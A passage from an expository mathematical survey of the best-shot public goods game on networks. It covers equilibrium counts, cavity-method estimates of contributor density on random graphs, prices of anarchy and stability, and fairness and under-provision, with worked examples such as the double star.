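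If no player has more than D neighbours, at least n/(D + 1) players must contribute, because each contributor serves at most D + 1 people, including themselves. If everyone has the same nonzero number of neighbours, at most half can contribute. With 20 players who have four neighbours each, these limits are 4 and 10. Dall'Asta and colleagues work through an example of such a network, where the equilibria have between 4 and 8 contributors.

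In an equilibrium with few contributors, the contributors must therefore have many neighbors on average. From small examples, Dall'Asta and colleagues draw the intuition that the number of contributors falls when better-connected players contribute. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail for individual players.

Suppose three roads meet at a central town, and each road leads to a near town and then a far town. The central town has three neighbours, each near town has two, and each far town has one. If the central town builds a library, the near towns free ride and all three far towns must build, which makes four libraries. If it doesn't build, exactly one of the two towns on each road does, which makes three. At least one of these three must be a near town, because the central town needs a neighbour with a library, so there are seven such equilibria. The central town therefore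 builds in only one of the eight equilibria, even though it has the most neighbours.

Comparing two players' neighbours is more informative than comparing their degrees. Suppose two players are not neighbours, and every neighbour of the first is also a neighbour of the second. If the second player contributes, none of that player's neighbours do, so the first player has no contributing neighbour and must contribute too. In the valley, A's only neighbour is B, who is also a neighbour of C, so A builds whenever C does. Two players with exactly the same neighbours make the same choice in every equilibrium, as the leaves of a star do.

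These results assume that players know who their neighbours are and can respond to what they do. Degree is a better guide to who contributes when players know only their own degree. Galeotti and colleagues show that if players also expect their neighbours' degrees to be unrelated to their own, those with more neighbours are never more likely to contribute, because each additional neighbour is another person who might contribute instead.

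## Equilibria on large random networks

A simple formula gives the equilibria of a ring, but most irregular networks have no such formula, so a computer has to search for their equilibria. Dall'Asta and colleagues found every equilibrium of two random networks of 20 players by checking all 2^20 (about a million) action profiles. A network of 100 players has far too many profiles to check, so for large networks researchers estimate the number of equilibria and how many contributors they have.

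### Two networks of twenty players

In the first network, each player has exactly four neighbours, chosen at random. The second is a scale-free network, in which a few players (the hubs) have many neighbours and most have few. Its average degree is also four, so each network has 40 links.

| Contributors | Equilibria, regular network | Equilibria, scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 |
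| 6 | 58 | 6 |
| 7 | 42 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 128 | 48 |

The regular network's equilibria have 6.1 contributors on average, and all but three of the 128 have 5, 6 or 7. The scale-free network has fewer equilibria, but they have 8.4 contributors on average, and the number of contributors varies much more (the standard deviation is 2.0, against 0.8 for the regular network).

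Unequal degrees widen the spread here by allowing more contributors. The limit of ten from the previous section holds only if everyone has four neighbours. On the scale-free network, many players with few neighbours can contribute while the hubs free ride. The 12 contributors in its largest equilibrium average at most 3.3 neighbours, since their degrees add up to at most 40, the number of links.

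Even at the other end of the range, where four contributors serve 16 free riders, hubs can free ride. In the equilibrium that Dall'Asta and colleagues illustrate, a player with ten neighbours free rides, while two of the contributors have only three neighbours each.

Two networks are limited evidence, and other networks of this size generated by the same random procedures had completely different distributions. But Dall'Asta and colleagues also compared 50 networks of each kind and found that the number of contributors varied much less between equilibria in the regular networks. They describe the regular network in the table as having an unusually wide spread, so the usual contrast is probably sharper than the table shows.

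### Entropy

Large random networks of the same kind resemble each other much more closely than small ones do. The useful quantity for comparing their equilibria is the contributor density ρ, the share of players who contribute. On a network of n players, the number of equilibria with density ρ is roughly

e^(n·s(ρ)),

where s(ρ) is the entropy, a term from physics for the logarithm of a number of possible states. Here it is the logarithm of the number of equilibria, divided by n. If s(ρ) is positive, the number of equilibria with that density grows exponentially with the size of the network. The range of possible densities ends where s(ρ) falls to zero.

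On a large network, a small difference in entropy means a very large difference in the number of equilibria. With 1,000 players, a density with an entropy of 0.25 has e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as many equilibria as one with an entropy of 0.20. Nearly all equilibria therefore have densities close to the one where the entropy peaks.

The ring is a convenient example because its equilibria can be counted exactly. The formula in the previous section for the number of equilibria with k contributors leads to

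s(ρ) = ρ ln ρ − (1 − 2ρ) ln(1 − 2ρ) − (3ρ − 1) ln(3ρ − 1).

The entropy is zero at ρ = 1/3 and ρ = 1/2, the two ends of the ring's range, and peaks at 0.281 when the density is about 0.411. Since e^0.281 is about 1.32, this agrees with the earlier result that each additional player raises the number of equilibria by about 32 per cent.

### The cavity method

For random networks, *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* estimates the entropy with the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. Computer scientists know its basic equations as belief propagation. The method relies on large random networks with a fixed average degree having few short cycles. Such a network looks like a tree near most players, so removing a player leaves that player's neighbours in branches that are almost independent of each other.

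Take two neighbours, i and j, and look at i's part of the network without j. There are three possibilities:

- Player i contributes and none of i's other neighbours do. Call the probability of this r₁.
- Player i doesn't contribute, but at least one of the other neighbours does. Call this r₀.
- Neither i nor any of the other neighbours contributes, so i needs j to contribute. Call this r₀₀.

On a regular network of degree K, the same three probabilities apply to every link. Player i has K − 1 neighbours besides j, each with three possibilities of their own, and this gives three equations:

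r₁ ∝ e^(−μ) (1 − r₁)^(K−1)

r₀ ∝ (1 − r₀₀)^(K−1) − r₀^(K−1)

r₀₀ ∝ r₀^(K−1)

The symbol ∝ means we divide the three results by their total so they add up to 1. In the first equation, i contributes, so none of the other neighbours can. In the second, i doesn't contribute, so none of the other neighbours can rely on i. The subtracted term removes the case where none of them contributes. That case belongs to the third equation, where each of them must have a contributing neighbour further out.

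The calculation weights each equilibrium by a factor of e^(−μ) per contributor. At μ = 0 all equilibria count equally. Equilibria with fewer contributors get more weight when μ is positive and less when it is negative.

Once we have the three probabilities, we can put player i back with all K neighbours. The density is

ρ = e^(−μ) (1 − r₁)^K / A, where A = e^(−μ) (1 − r₁)^K + (1 − r₀₀)^K − r₀^K,

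and the entropy is

s(ρ) = μρ + ln A − (K/2) ln B, where B = r₀² + 2r₁(r₀ + r₀₀).

A covers the ways a player and their neighbours can fit together, and B covers the ways the two ends of a link can fit together. We subtract a term for each of the K/2 links per player because A counts every link from both ends. Repeating the calculation for many values of μ gives the whole entropy curve.

With K = 4 and μ = 0, the solution is r₁ ≈ 0.330, r₀ ≈ 0.517 and r₀₀ ≈ 0.152. The most common density is about 0.31, with an entropy of about 0.25. Each additional player raises the number of equilibria by about 28 per cent. For separate triangles the increase is 44 per cent, the highest rate possible on any network.

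As a rough check, these figures imply about 141 equilibria on a regular network of 20 players, with 6.2 contributors on average. The network in the table has 128, with 6.1 contributors on average. The close agreement is partly luck, because the method is meant for large networks and small ones vary a lot. K = 2 is a better test, and there the equations reproduce the exact peak for the ring.

The calculation is harder when degrees differ. In an Erdős–Rényi network, every pair of players has the same small chance of being linked, so degrees vary randomly around their mean, z. The values of r₁, r₀ and r₀₀ then differ from link to link, and the calculation has to find their distribution across the network. In practice, a computer stores a large sample of these values and updates them repeatedly until their distribution stabilizes.

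### The range of densities

The table gives the range of densities that *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* predicts with the cavity method, along with limits from the simpler first-moment method.

| Network | Mean degree | First-moment lower limit | Cavity minimum | Cavity maximum | First-moment upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3 | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.458 | 0.649 |
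| Regular | 4 | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0.419 | 0.578 |
| Regular | 5 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.387 | 0.522 |
| Regular | 10 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.287 | 0.359 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 3 | 0.253 | 0.301 | 0.561 | 0.631 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 4 | 0.216 | 0.244 | 0.504 | 0.564 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 5 | 0.190 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.511 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 10 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.331 | 0.355 |

The first-moment method averages the number of equilibria with a given density over all networks of a given kind. If this average tends to zero as networks grow, so does the chance that a network has any such equilibrium. On Erdős–Rényi networks, the average grows or shrinks at the rate

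−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) − zρ²/2 + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − e^(−zρ)).

The first two terms count the ways to choose the contributors. The third accounts for the chance that no two contributors are neighbours, and the last for the chance that every non-contributor has a contributing neighbour. The limits in the table are the densities at which the total falls to zero.

For regular networks, the corresponding formula treats links as independent, which they aren't if everyone must have the same degree. The resulting upper limits of 0.649, 0.578 and 0.522 are redundant because at most half of the players on a regular network can contribute. At degree 3, the lower limit of 0.233 is weaker than the n/(D + 1) limit from the previous section, which gives a density of 1/4.

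Unequal degrees affect the cavity ranges in the same way as they affect the two small networks. At mean degree 4, the range is 0.223 to 0.419 on regular networks and 0.244 to 0.504 on Erdős–Rényi networks. Both ends are higher when degrees vary, but the upper end rises about four times as much as the lower. Both kinds of network have fewer contributors when people have more neighbours, because each contributor can serve more people and rules out more potential contributors.

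### How far to trust the range

The cavity method's equations are exact on trees. On a random network, they rely on the assumption that distant players' actions are almost unrelated, so the method does not prove its results there. Physicists call a system replica symmetric if this assumption holds.

The assumption works well for common densities. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* also estimated the entropy by simulation, using 50 networks of each kind, with 1,000 players per network and mean degree 4. The results agreed with the cavity curve wherever the equations were stable.

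The equations break down near the maximum density. A small error in one player's probabilities should fade as the calculation passes it from neighbour to neighbour, but on regular networks of degree 4 it grows once the density exceeds 0.381. The top of the predicted range, from 0.381 to 0.419, is therefore unreliable. This probably happens because of replica symmetry breaking, in which equilibria with very many contributors fall into separate clusters and what players do in one part of the network reveals something about players far away.

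The equations are better behaved at low densities, although for degree 7 and above the computation needs extra smoothing to converge there. A more elaborate calculation for degree 3 showed signs of clustering very close to the minimum, but its statistical errors were large.

The second-moment method is a standard way to prove that equilibria exist at a given density. It compares the average squared number of equilibria with the square of the average. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* reports that the method gives no useful result on either kind of network. A few networks with very many equilibria can dominate the averages, which then reveal little about a typical network.

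More is known about the largest equilibria, because they are maximum independent sets, which mathematicians have studied for decades. Marc Lelarge and Mendes Oulamara proved that formulas allowing for several levels of clustering give an upper limit on the share of nodes in such a set, whatever parameter values one chooses. In *Improved replica bounds for the independence ratio of random regular graphs*, Harangi (2022) used a computer to search for values that made this limit as low as possible, and obtained 0.4508 for degree 3, 0.4111 for degree 4 and 0.3792 for degree 5. The cavity maxima in the table are therefore too high, but they exceed these limits by only 0.007 or 0.008.

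*Local algorithms, regular graphs of large girth, and random regular graphs* (2013) collects limits from the other direction, found using algorithms that build independent sets step by step and whose outcomes can be calculated. On almost every large regular network of degree 4, the largest equilibrium has a density of at least 0.392, and the smallest has a density between 0.2236 and 0.244.

The first of these last two figures is almost exactly the cavity minimum, and the two also agree to within 0.001 for degrees 3, 5, 6 and 7. This may not be a coincidence, because Harangi points out that for independent sets in general, the simplest cavity formula gives the same upper limit as a first-moment calculation that Béla Bollobás published in 1981. If the same holds for equilibria, the cavity minimum is a firm lower limit on regular networks. It is less certain that equilibria exist all the way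 down to that limit, but a search on networks of 10,000 players found some with a density of 0.228. The highest density it found was 0.408, just below Harangi's limit.

The theory of the upper end is nearly complete for large degrees. Ding, Sly and Sun (2013), in *Maximum independent sets on random regular graphs*, determined the size of the largest independent set for all sufficiently large degrees. Their result confirmed physicists' prediction, which allowed for one level of clustering. Researchers expect that prediction to be exact from degree 20 upwards, but for smaller degrees the calculation seems to require an infinite hierarchy of clusters within clusters.

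Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-freeness for Random Regular Graphs up to the Replica Symmetry Breaking Threshold*, proved where the simple cavity formula for independent sets stops being correct. For every degree d from 3 upwards there is a threshold density, below which the formula is right and above which it fails. For large d the threshold is approximately

(2 ln d − 2 ln ln d + 0.61) / d.

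The density of the largest independent sets is about (2 ln d)/d, so when d is very large the formula fails only in a relatively narrow band at the top. The theorem covers all independent sets, not just the maximal ones, so it doesn't prove the entropy curve for equilibria. But it makes the curve more believable, because the failure at high densities appears to come from the rule that contributors can't be neighbours, which also applies to equilibria.

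### Adding contributors at random

The entropy shows which densities are common among equilibria, but players may be more likely to reach some equilibria than others. A simple way to reach an equilibrium is to follow the procedure from the previous section, picking each new contributor at random from the undecided players. Physicists and computer scientists call this Gazmuri's algorithm.

On an Erdős–Rényi network, suppose that a share u of the players is still undecided. The procedure has not yet used any information about links between them, so the next contributor has on average zu undecided neighbours. Each step therefore removes 1 + zu undecided players on average. If t is the number of contributors so far divided by n, then

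du/dt = −1 − zu.

At the start u = 1, and the solution is u = ((z + 1) e^(−zt) − 1)/z. This reaches zero, and the procedure ends, when

t = ln(z + 1)/z.

Since t counts the contributors, this is also the final density. For z = 4 it is (ln 5)/4, or about 0.40.

On a regular network, we can think of each player as holding K loose link ends, and pair up the ends at random as the procedure needs them. Each contributor's K ends pair with K others, so after tn contributors, Kn(1 − 2t) ends are still loose. The undecided players hold Kun of them, so each of the next contributor's links leads to an undecided player with probability u/(1 − 2t). This gives

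du/dt = −1 − Ku/(1 − 2t).

For K above 2, the solution is u = ((K − 1)(1 − 2t)^(K/2) − (1 − 2t))/(K − 2), which reaches zero at

t = 1/2 − (1/2)(K − 1)^(2/(2−K)).

For K = 4, the last term is half of 3^(−1), or 1/6, so the final density is exactly 1/3. (On a ring, where K = 2, the formula has to be replaced by its limit, (1 − e^(−2))/2, or about 0.432.)

The final density varies very little on large networks. The probability of a noticeably different one shrinks exponentially with the number of players, and simulations with 100 to 1,000 players confirmed the calculated rates.

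These densities are a little higher than the most common densities among equilibria. At degree 4 the procedure reaches 0.333, while the entropy peaks at about 0.31. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* found the same bias on both kinds of network but did not identify the cause. A ring of six players shows how it can arise. The ring has five equilibria, two with three contributors and three with two contributors. Suppose the procedure picks player 1 first. Players 2 and 6 then free ride, and 3, 4 and 5 are undecided. If the next pick is 4, the procedure ends with two contributors, but if it is 3 or 5, it ends with three. The chance of three contributors is therefore 2/3, even though only 2/5 of the equilibria have three.

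The extra contributors make an equilibrium easier to reach because they give free riders more than one contributing neighbour. When players 1, 3 and 5 contribute, each free rider has two such neighbours, and only one of them needs to come before the free rider in the random order. When players 1 and 4 contribute, each free rider has only one, so fewer orders lead to that equilibrium.

The bias can be much stronger when degrees are very unequal. On a star with 11 leaves, the hub is picked first with probability 1/12. Otherwise all 11 leaves contribute, although this is one of two equilibria.

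The order in which players are picked affects the density of contributors. *Sequential Algorithms and Independent Sets Discovering on Large Sparse Random Graphs* (2020) compares picking players at random with always picking a player who has the fewest undecided neighbours. On regular networks, the second rule produces considerably more contributors and closes more than half of the gap between random picking and the maximum.

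When the degree K is very large, random picking gives a density of about (ln K)/K, half the maximum. Harangi mentions a theorem by Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág that local algorithms, in which each player's choice depends only on random numbers and the nearby network, can't exceed half the maximum density at such degrees.

### The mean-field estimate

Dunia López-Pintado published an earlier estimate of the contributor density in 2008, which *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* summarizes for regular networks. In López-Pintado's model, players revise their actions one at a time, and each switches to a best reply. The estimate is a mean-field one, which means that it treats each neighbour as contributing with probability ρ, independently of everyone else. A player then has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − ρ)^K, and the density changes at the rate

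dρ/dt = (1 − ρ)(1 − ρ)^K − ρ(1 − (1 − ρ)^K) = (1 − ρ)^K − ρ.

The first term is for non-contributors who start because no neighbour contributes, and the second is for contributors who stop because a neighbour contributes. The density settles where ρ = (1 − ρ)^K. For K = 4 this is about 0.28, below the 1/3 from random picking.

| Degree | Mean-field estimate | Most common density (cavity method) | Random picking |
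|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.382 | 0.411 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.352 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.312 | 0.333 |

The mean-field estimate is too low because neighbours' actions are not independent. If players on a network of degree 4 contributed independently with probability 0.276, about 20 per cent would be contributors who wanted to stop, and an equal share would be non-contributors who wanted to start. The density would therefore stay the same, but the players would be far from an equilibrium.

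In an actual equilibrium, the contributors are exactly the players with no contributing neighbour, so ρ is the share of such players. The formula (1 − ρ)^K gives the wrong share because it assumes independence. When a third of the players contribute and K = 4, it gives (2/3)^4, or about 20 per cent. The true share is a third, because every neighbour of a contributor must be a free rider.

Simulations in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* support the higher figure. Players started with random actions and then switched to best replies. The final density of contributors hardly depended on how many contributed at the start, and it was reasonably close to the density from random picking.

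## What is under-provided, and what is only misallocated

As long as c is below v, every player in a pure equilibrium either contributes or has a neighbor who does, so there is no under-provision. Total payoff can still fall short of its maximum, because more players contribute than necessary or because the wrong ones do. Under-provision can occur if players randomize or don't know the network.

### The smallest dominating set

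If s players are served and k players contribute, the total payoff is sv − kc. Any player who isn't served can raise this total by at least v − c by contributing, so an outcome with the highest total must serve everyone. The total is then nv − kc, which is highest when k is as small as possible. The optimal set of contributors is therefore a smallest dominating set, as Hirvonen and colleagues point out.

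Every equilibrium is also a dominating set, so no equilibrium has fewer contributors than the optimum. If we measure provision by the number of contributions, the best-shot game with c below v can over-provide but not under-provide.

Dall'Asta and colleagues judge efficiency by total cost alone. This ranks the equilibria correctly, but even the cheapest one may cost more than the optimum, because an equilibrium has to be independent as well as dominating, and a smallest dominating set need not be independent.

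If costs differ between players, the optimum is the dominating set with the lowest total cost, which may not be the smallest. Suppose three towns P, Q and R lie in a row and each values a library at 10. Building costs Q 9 but costs P and R only 2 each. The total payoff is 21 if Q builds and 26 if P and R do. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first is inefficient because Q builds instead of P and R.

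### The double star

A double star has two linked hubs, each with its own leaves. Suppose each hub has four leaves, so there are ten players, and let v = 1 and c = 0.5.

The total payoff is highest when both hubs contribute, at 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9. One contributor can't serve everyone, because a leaf is served only if it or its own hub contributes.

This isn't an equilibrium, because the hubs are neighbours and either can stop contributing, use the other's good and save 0.5. If one does, its four leaves lose 1 each, and the total falls from 9 to 5.5. Those leaves then contribute, gaining 0.5 each, which raises the total to 7.5 and produces an equilibrium.

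The double star has three equilibria. In two of them, one hub contributes along with the other hub's leaves, which makes 5 contributors and a total of 7.5. In the third, all 8 leaves contribute and the total is 6. Everyone has the good in all three, but the first two have three more contributors than needed and the third has six more.

### Prices of anarchy and stability

Computer scientists measure such losses with two ratios. The price of anarchy compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) argue that the price of stability is the relevant measure when a planner can propose an outcome to the players but can't enforce it. The best the planner can do is propose the best equilibrium.

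Both ratios can use either payoffs or numbers of contributors. Hirvonen and colleagues divide the optimal total payoff by the equilibrium total. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of buyers in equilibrium by the optimal number. The table gives both versions for the double star and for a star with nine leaves, where c is 0.9.

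| | Double star, c = 0.5 | Ten-player star, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors: optimum, best and worst equilibrium | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 9 |
| Total payoff: optimum, best and worst equilibrium | 9, 7.5, 6 | 9.1, 9.1, 1.9 |
| Price of stability, by payoff | 1.2 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy, by payoff | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Price of stability, by contributors | 2.5 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy, by contributors | 4 | 9 |

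On the star, the optimum is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. But the players may still end up in the equilibrium where the nine leaves contribute.

The two versions differ so much because the payoff version includes the value of the good, which everyone gets in every equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues set payoffs at 0 for a served player who doesn't buy, −c for a buyer and −1 for a player who goes without. This is the same game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so nobody's best reply changes. But the total payoff in equilibrium is now minus the total cost, and the ratio of costs equals the ratio of the numbers of contributors.

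The payoff version also depends heavily on c. If c were 0.5, the star's price of anarchy would be 9.5/5.5, or about 1.7, instead of 4.8. It is always below v/(v − c), because every player gets at least v − c in equilibrium and nobody can get more than v. That bound is 2 when c is half of v and 10 when c is nine tenths of v.

When we count contributors, the price of anarchy is at most D, the largest number of neighbours any player has. Each equilibrium contributor either contributes in the optimum or has a neighbour who does. An optimal contributor who also contributes in the equilibrium has no neighbours who contribute there, and any other optimal contributor has at most D such neighbours. So the equilibrium has at most D times as many contributors as the optimum. The star, where D = 9, reaches this limit.

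Losses are smaller when everyone has the same number of neighbours. At most half of the players then contribute, so with v = 1 the average payoff is at least 1 − c/2, and the price of anarchy by payoff is below 2. Hirvonen and colleagues describe networks of degree d where the best equilibrium has n/(d + 1) contributors, the fewest possible, and the worst has n/2. The price of anarchy there is exactly

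(1 − c/(d + 1)) / (1 − c/2).

For d = 3 and c = 0.9, this is about 1.4.

### How far the best equilibrium can be from the optimum

If each hub has m leaves instead of four, the double star's optimum still has 2 contributors, but its best equilibrium has m + 1. The price of stability by contributors is therefore (m + 1)/2, which grows without limit as m increases. *Bounds for the ratio between the independent domination number and the domination number* (Brinkmann and Van Overberghe, 2026) uses a tree of this kind to make the same point.

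This is much worse than in the game that Anshelevich and colleagues studied, where players build links and split each link's cost equally among its users. The price of stability there is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n players, or about 5.2 for 100 players. A double star with 100 players has a price of stability of 25.

Large losses of this kind require players with many neighbours. *The ratio of domination and independent domination numbers on trees* (Wang and Wei, 2016) shows that on a tree the ratio is never more than D/2, where D is the largest number of neighbours any player has. The double star with four leaves per hub reaches this limit, since its hubs have five neighbours and its ratio is 5/2. Brinkmann and Van Overberghe prove the same limit for all networks when D is between 3 and 6.

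At D = 7, the limit of D/2 no longer holds for all networks. One counterexample has three hubs, all linked to one another, with five leaves each. The three hubs can serve everyone, but only one of them can contribute in equilibrium. The other two hubs' ten leaves must then contribute, so the best equilibrium has 11 contributors. The ratio is 11/3, slightly more than 7/2, and Brinkmann and Van Overberghe's results imply that it can't be higher at D = 7.

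The optimum can be unstable even when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Brinkmann and Van Overberghe give an example with 13 players, numbered 0 to 12 around a ring. Each is linked to the players one and three steps away in both directions, so everyone has four neighbours. Players 0, 5 and 10 can serve everyone, but 0 and 10 are neighbours, so this isn't an equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium has five contributors. At c = 0.5, the total payoff is 11.5 in the optimum and 10.5 in the best equilibrium, a modest loss.

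The best equilibrium is always optimal on networks where no player has three neighbours who are all unlinked to each other, such as rings, paths and complete networks. Suppose two members of a smallest dominating set, u and w, are neighbours. Some players outside the set must rely on w alone, because otherwise w could be dropped. These players are not linked to u, so they must all be linked to each other, or two of them and u would be three unlinked neighbours of w. We can therefore replace w with any one of them, who will serve the rest, while u serves w. The new set is the same size and still serves everyone, but has fewer links between its members. Repeating this step eventually produces an independent set, which is an equilibrium.

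### Why every equilibrium is Pareto efficient

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. When c is below v, every pure equilibrium of the best-shot game is Pareto efficient, even the star equilibrium with a total payoff of 1.9. *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game* (Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues, 2016) reports this result, which has a short proof.

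Take any equilibrium and suppose that moving to a new outcome leaves nobody worse off. Free riders get v in the equilibrium and contributors get only v − c, so no free rider can contribute in the new outcome. If an original contributor stopped, their payoff would fall from v − c to 0, because all of their neighbours are free riders who still don't contribute. So every original contributor must continue, and the new outcome is the same as the old one.

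The argument doesn't require equal costs. It also rules out improvements by lottery, because a free rider who already gets v would have to get v in every possible outcome of the lottery.

A Pareto efficient outcome can have a low total payoff, because Pareto efficiency doesn't weigh one player's loss against another's gain. Call the hubs of the double star X and Y, and suppose the contributors are X and the four leaves of Y. If Y contributed instead of its leaves, each leaf would gain 0.5 and Y would lose 0.5. The total would rise by 1.5, but the change isn't a Pareto improvement because Y is worse off.

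Payments between players could make it an equilibrium for both hubs to contribute. Suppose each of Y's leaves pays 0.15 to each hub if that hub contributes. Both hubs then get 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than the 1 either would get by stopping. Y's leaves get 0.7 instead of 0.5, and X's leaves still get 1. Komarovsky and colleagues prove that side payments can stabilize an outcome with the highest total payoff in the best-shot game in general. The equilibria are Pareto efficient only if players can't make such payments.

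### When the good costs more than one player would pay

The good is under-provided if c is above v. Contributing then costs a player more than the good is worth to them, so in the only equilibrium no one contributes.

Consider a hub with four leaves, where v = 1 and c = 1.5. If the hub contributed, it would get −0.5 and each leaf would get 1, for a total of 3.5. In equilibrium nobody contributes, so the total is 0. Even a leaf's contribution would benefit the group, since it would give two players 1 each at a cost of 1.5.

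The optimum may leave some players without access when c is above v, because serving one more player can cost more than it is worth. In the valley, suppose a library is still worth 10 to each town but costs 15. If only B builds, three towns have a library within reach and the total payoff is 30 − 15 = 15. A second library would serve only D, adding 10 in value and 15 in cost. The optimum is therefore one library, in B or C, while the equilibrium has none.

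The equilibrium in which no one contributes is Pareto efficient among outcomes without randomization, because any contributor would get less than the equilibrium payoff of 0. But a lottery would make everyone better off. Suppose the hub of the five-player star contributes half the time, and a randomly chosen leaf contributes otherwise. The expected payoff is then 0.25 for the hub and about 0.44 for each leaf. The lottery isn't self-enforcing, though, because whoever it selects would do better to refuse.

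### The benefits that players ignore

The double star and the five-player star are both inefficient because players ignore what their contributions are worth to their neighbours. If a contribution serves g neighbours who would otherwise go without, it raises the total payoff by gv more than it raises the contributor's own payoff.

The payoff changes are the same in both cases. On the double star, if hub X contributes and the leaves' actions are held fixed, a contribution by Y lowers Y's payoff by 0.5 and gives each of its four leaves 1, so the total rises by 3.5. On the five-player star with c = 1.5, a contribution by the hub also lowers its payoff by 0.5 and gives the leaves 4 in total, so the total again rises by 3.5. In both cases the hub considers only its own loss and doesn't contribute.

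The leaves respond differently on the two networks. On the double star, they can each gain 0.5 by providing the good themselves, which recovers 2 of the lost 3.5. The remaining 1.5 is the loss from misallocation. On the five-player star, providing the good would cost a leaf more than the good is worth to it, so none of the 3.5 is recovered and the result is under-provision.

If all players cared about the total payoff instead of their own, the optimum would always be an equilibrium, since no change by one player could raise the total. But worse equilibria could also survive. Suppose the nine leaves of the ten-player star contribute. If the hub contributed too, it would add a cost of 0.9 without serving anyone new, so the total would fall. The total would rise only once the leaves stopped contributing, which would save 8.1. Even a hub that cared about the total would therefore need to expect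 the leaves to stop, which is why Hirvonen and colleagues describe the game as a problem of coordination as well as free riding.

### Fairness between contributors and free riders

In any equilibrium with equal costs, a contributor's payoff is c lower than a free rider's. But a contributor is no worse off than they would be without neighbours, because they would then provide the good themselves and get the same v − c. A contributor can complain only that free riders benefit from having neighbours while contributors do not.

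Darvariu and colleagues measure fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of payoffs, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same. With k contributors among n players and equal costs, the coefficient works out as

k(n − k)c / (n(nv − kc)).

On the double star, fairness is 0.91 in the optimum, 0.83 in the equilibria with 5 contributors and 0.87 in the one with 8. The worst equilibrium is slightly fairer than the best ones because most players are in the same poor position. On the ten-player star, the equilibrium in which the hub contributes has both the higher total payoff and the higher fairness, 0.91 compared with 0.57 in the other equilibrium. If everyone contributed, the outcome would be perfectly fair but inefficient. On the double star, each player would get 0.5, for a total of only 5.

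Taking turns is sometimes a better way to share the burden. Each player on the double star contributes in exactly one of the two equilibria with 5 contributors. If the players alternated between these equilibria, each would get an average payoff of 0.75, and the total would stay at 7.5, the highest in any equilibrium. Alternating between the two equilibria on the ten-player star would also equalize average payoffs, at 0.55 each, but it would reduce the average total to 5.5, from 9.1 when the hub always contributes.

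### If extra contributions still have value

The conclusion that nothing is under-provided when c is below v depends on extra contributions being worthless. Suppose each contribution after the first, by a player or their neighbours, adds w to that player's payoff. As long as w is below c, a player with a contributing neighbour still prefers to free ride, so the equilibria don't change, but the optimum may change a great deal.

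Suppose three players are all neighbours, with v = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.4. In equilibrium one player contributes and gets 0.5, and the other two get 1 each. If all three contributed, each would get 1 + 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.3. Everyone would be better off, so the equilibrium isn't Pareto efficient. But the players can't sustain the better outcome, because any one of them could get 1.4 by stopping. This is a familiar kind of under-provision, similar to a prisoner's dilemma, even though each player would contribute if no one else did.

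Once everyone is served, another contribution from a player with d neighbours adds w to the payoffs of d + 1 people, so it raises the total payoff if w(d + 1) is more than c. Even when w is small, a contribution from a well-connected free rider can therefore raise the total payoff.

The ranking of equilibria changes too. If the contributors' degrees add up to M, their contributions reach players k + M times in total. The first contribution to reach each of the n players is worth v, and the other k + M − n are worth w each, so the total payoff is

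nv − kc + w(k + M − n).

When w is 0, fewer contributors are always better. As w approaches c, the total approaches n(v − c) + cM, and the best equilibrium is the one whose contributors have the most neighbours in total, regardless of how many contributors there are. On the ten-player star, M is 9 in both equilibria. Their totals, which are 9.1 and 1.9 when w is 0, become equal in this limit because the hub benefits from all nine leaves' contributions.

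Pandit and Kulkarni prove corresponding results for contributions of any size. If extra contributions are worth almost as much as they cost, the best equilibrium is the one whose specialists have the highest total degree. If extra contributions are worth almost nothing, the best equilibrium is the one with the fewest specialists, although they prove this only for networks without cycles. Bramoullé and Kranton similarly found that society can benefit when some players contribute and others free ride, if the contributors are collectively linked to many people.

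In *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game* (Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues, 2018), players also gain from having several neighbours who buy the good. In simulations on randomly generated games, players who switched to best replies ended up in equilibria with lower total payoffs than the outcomes they started from. This is probably because players with a neighbour who bought the good stopped buying it themselves, although their purchases still benefited others.

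## Under-provision when players are uncertain

In a pure equilibrium, every free rider has a neighbour who is certain to contribute. Without that certainty, two neighbours may each count on someone else to contribute, and both go without the good even though c is below v. This can happen when players randomize, or when they decide before they know who their neighbours will be.

### Mixed equilibria

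In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomizes between contributing and not contributing. A player is willing to do this only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose everyone has d neighbours and contributes with the same probability p, independently of the others. Contributing yields v − c for certain. Not contributing yields v unless all d neighbours also fail to contribute, which happens with probability (1 − p)^d. The expected payoffs are equal when

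v − c = v(1 − (1 − p)^d), or (1 − p)^d = c/v.

Each player therefore contributes with probability 1 − (c/v)^(1/d). A player is unserved if neither they nor any of their d neighbours contribute, and the chance of this is

(1 − p)^(d+1) = (c/v)^((d+1)/d).

The table gives both probabilities for a good that costs half of what it is worth to one player.

| Degree | Chance that a player contributes | Chance that a player is unserved |
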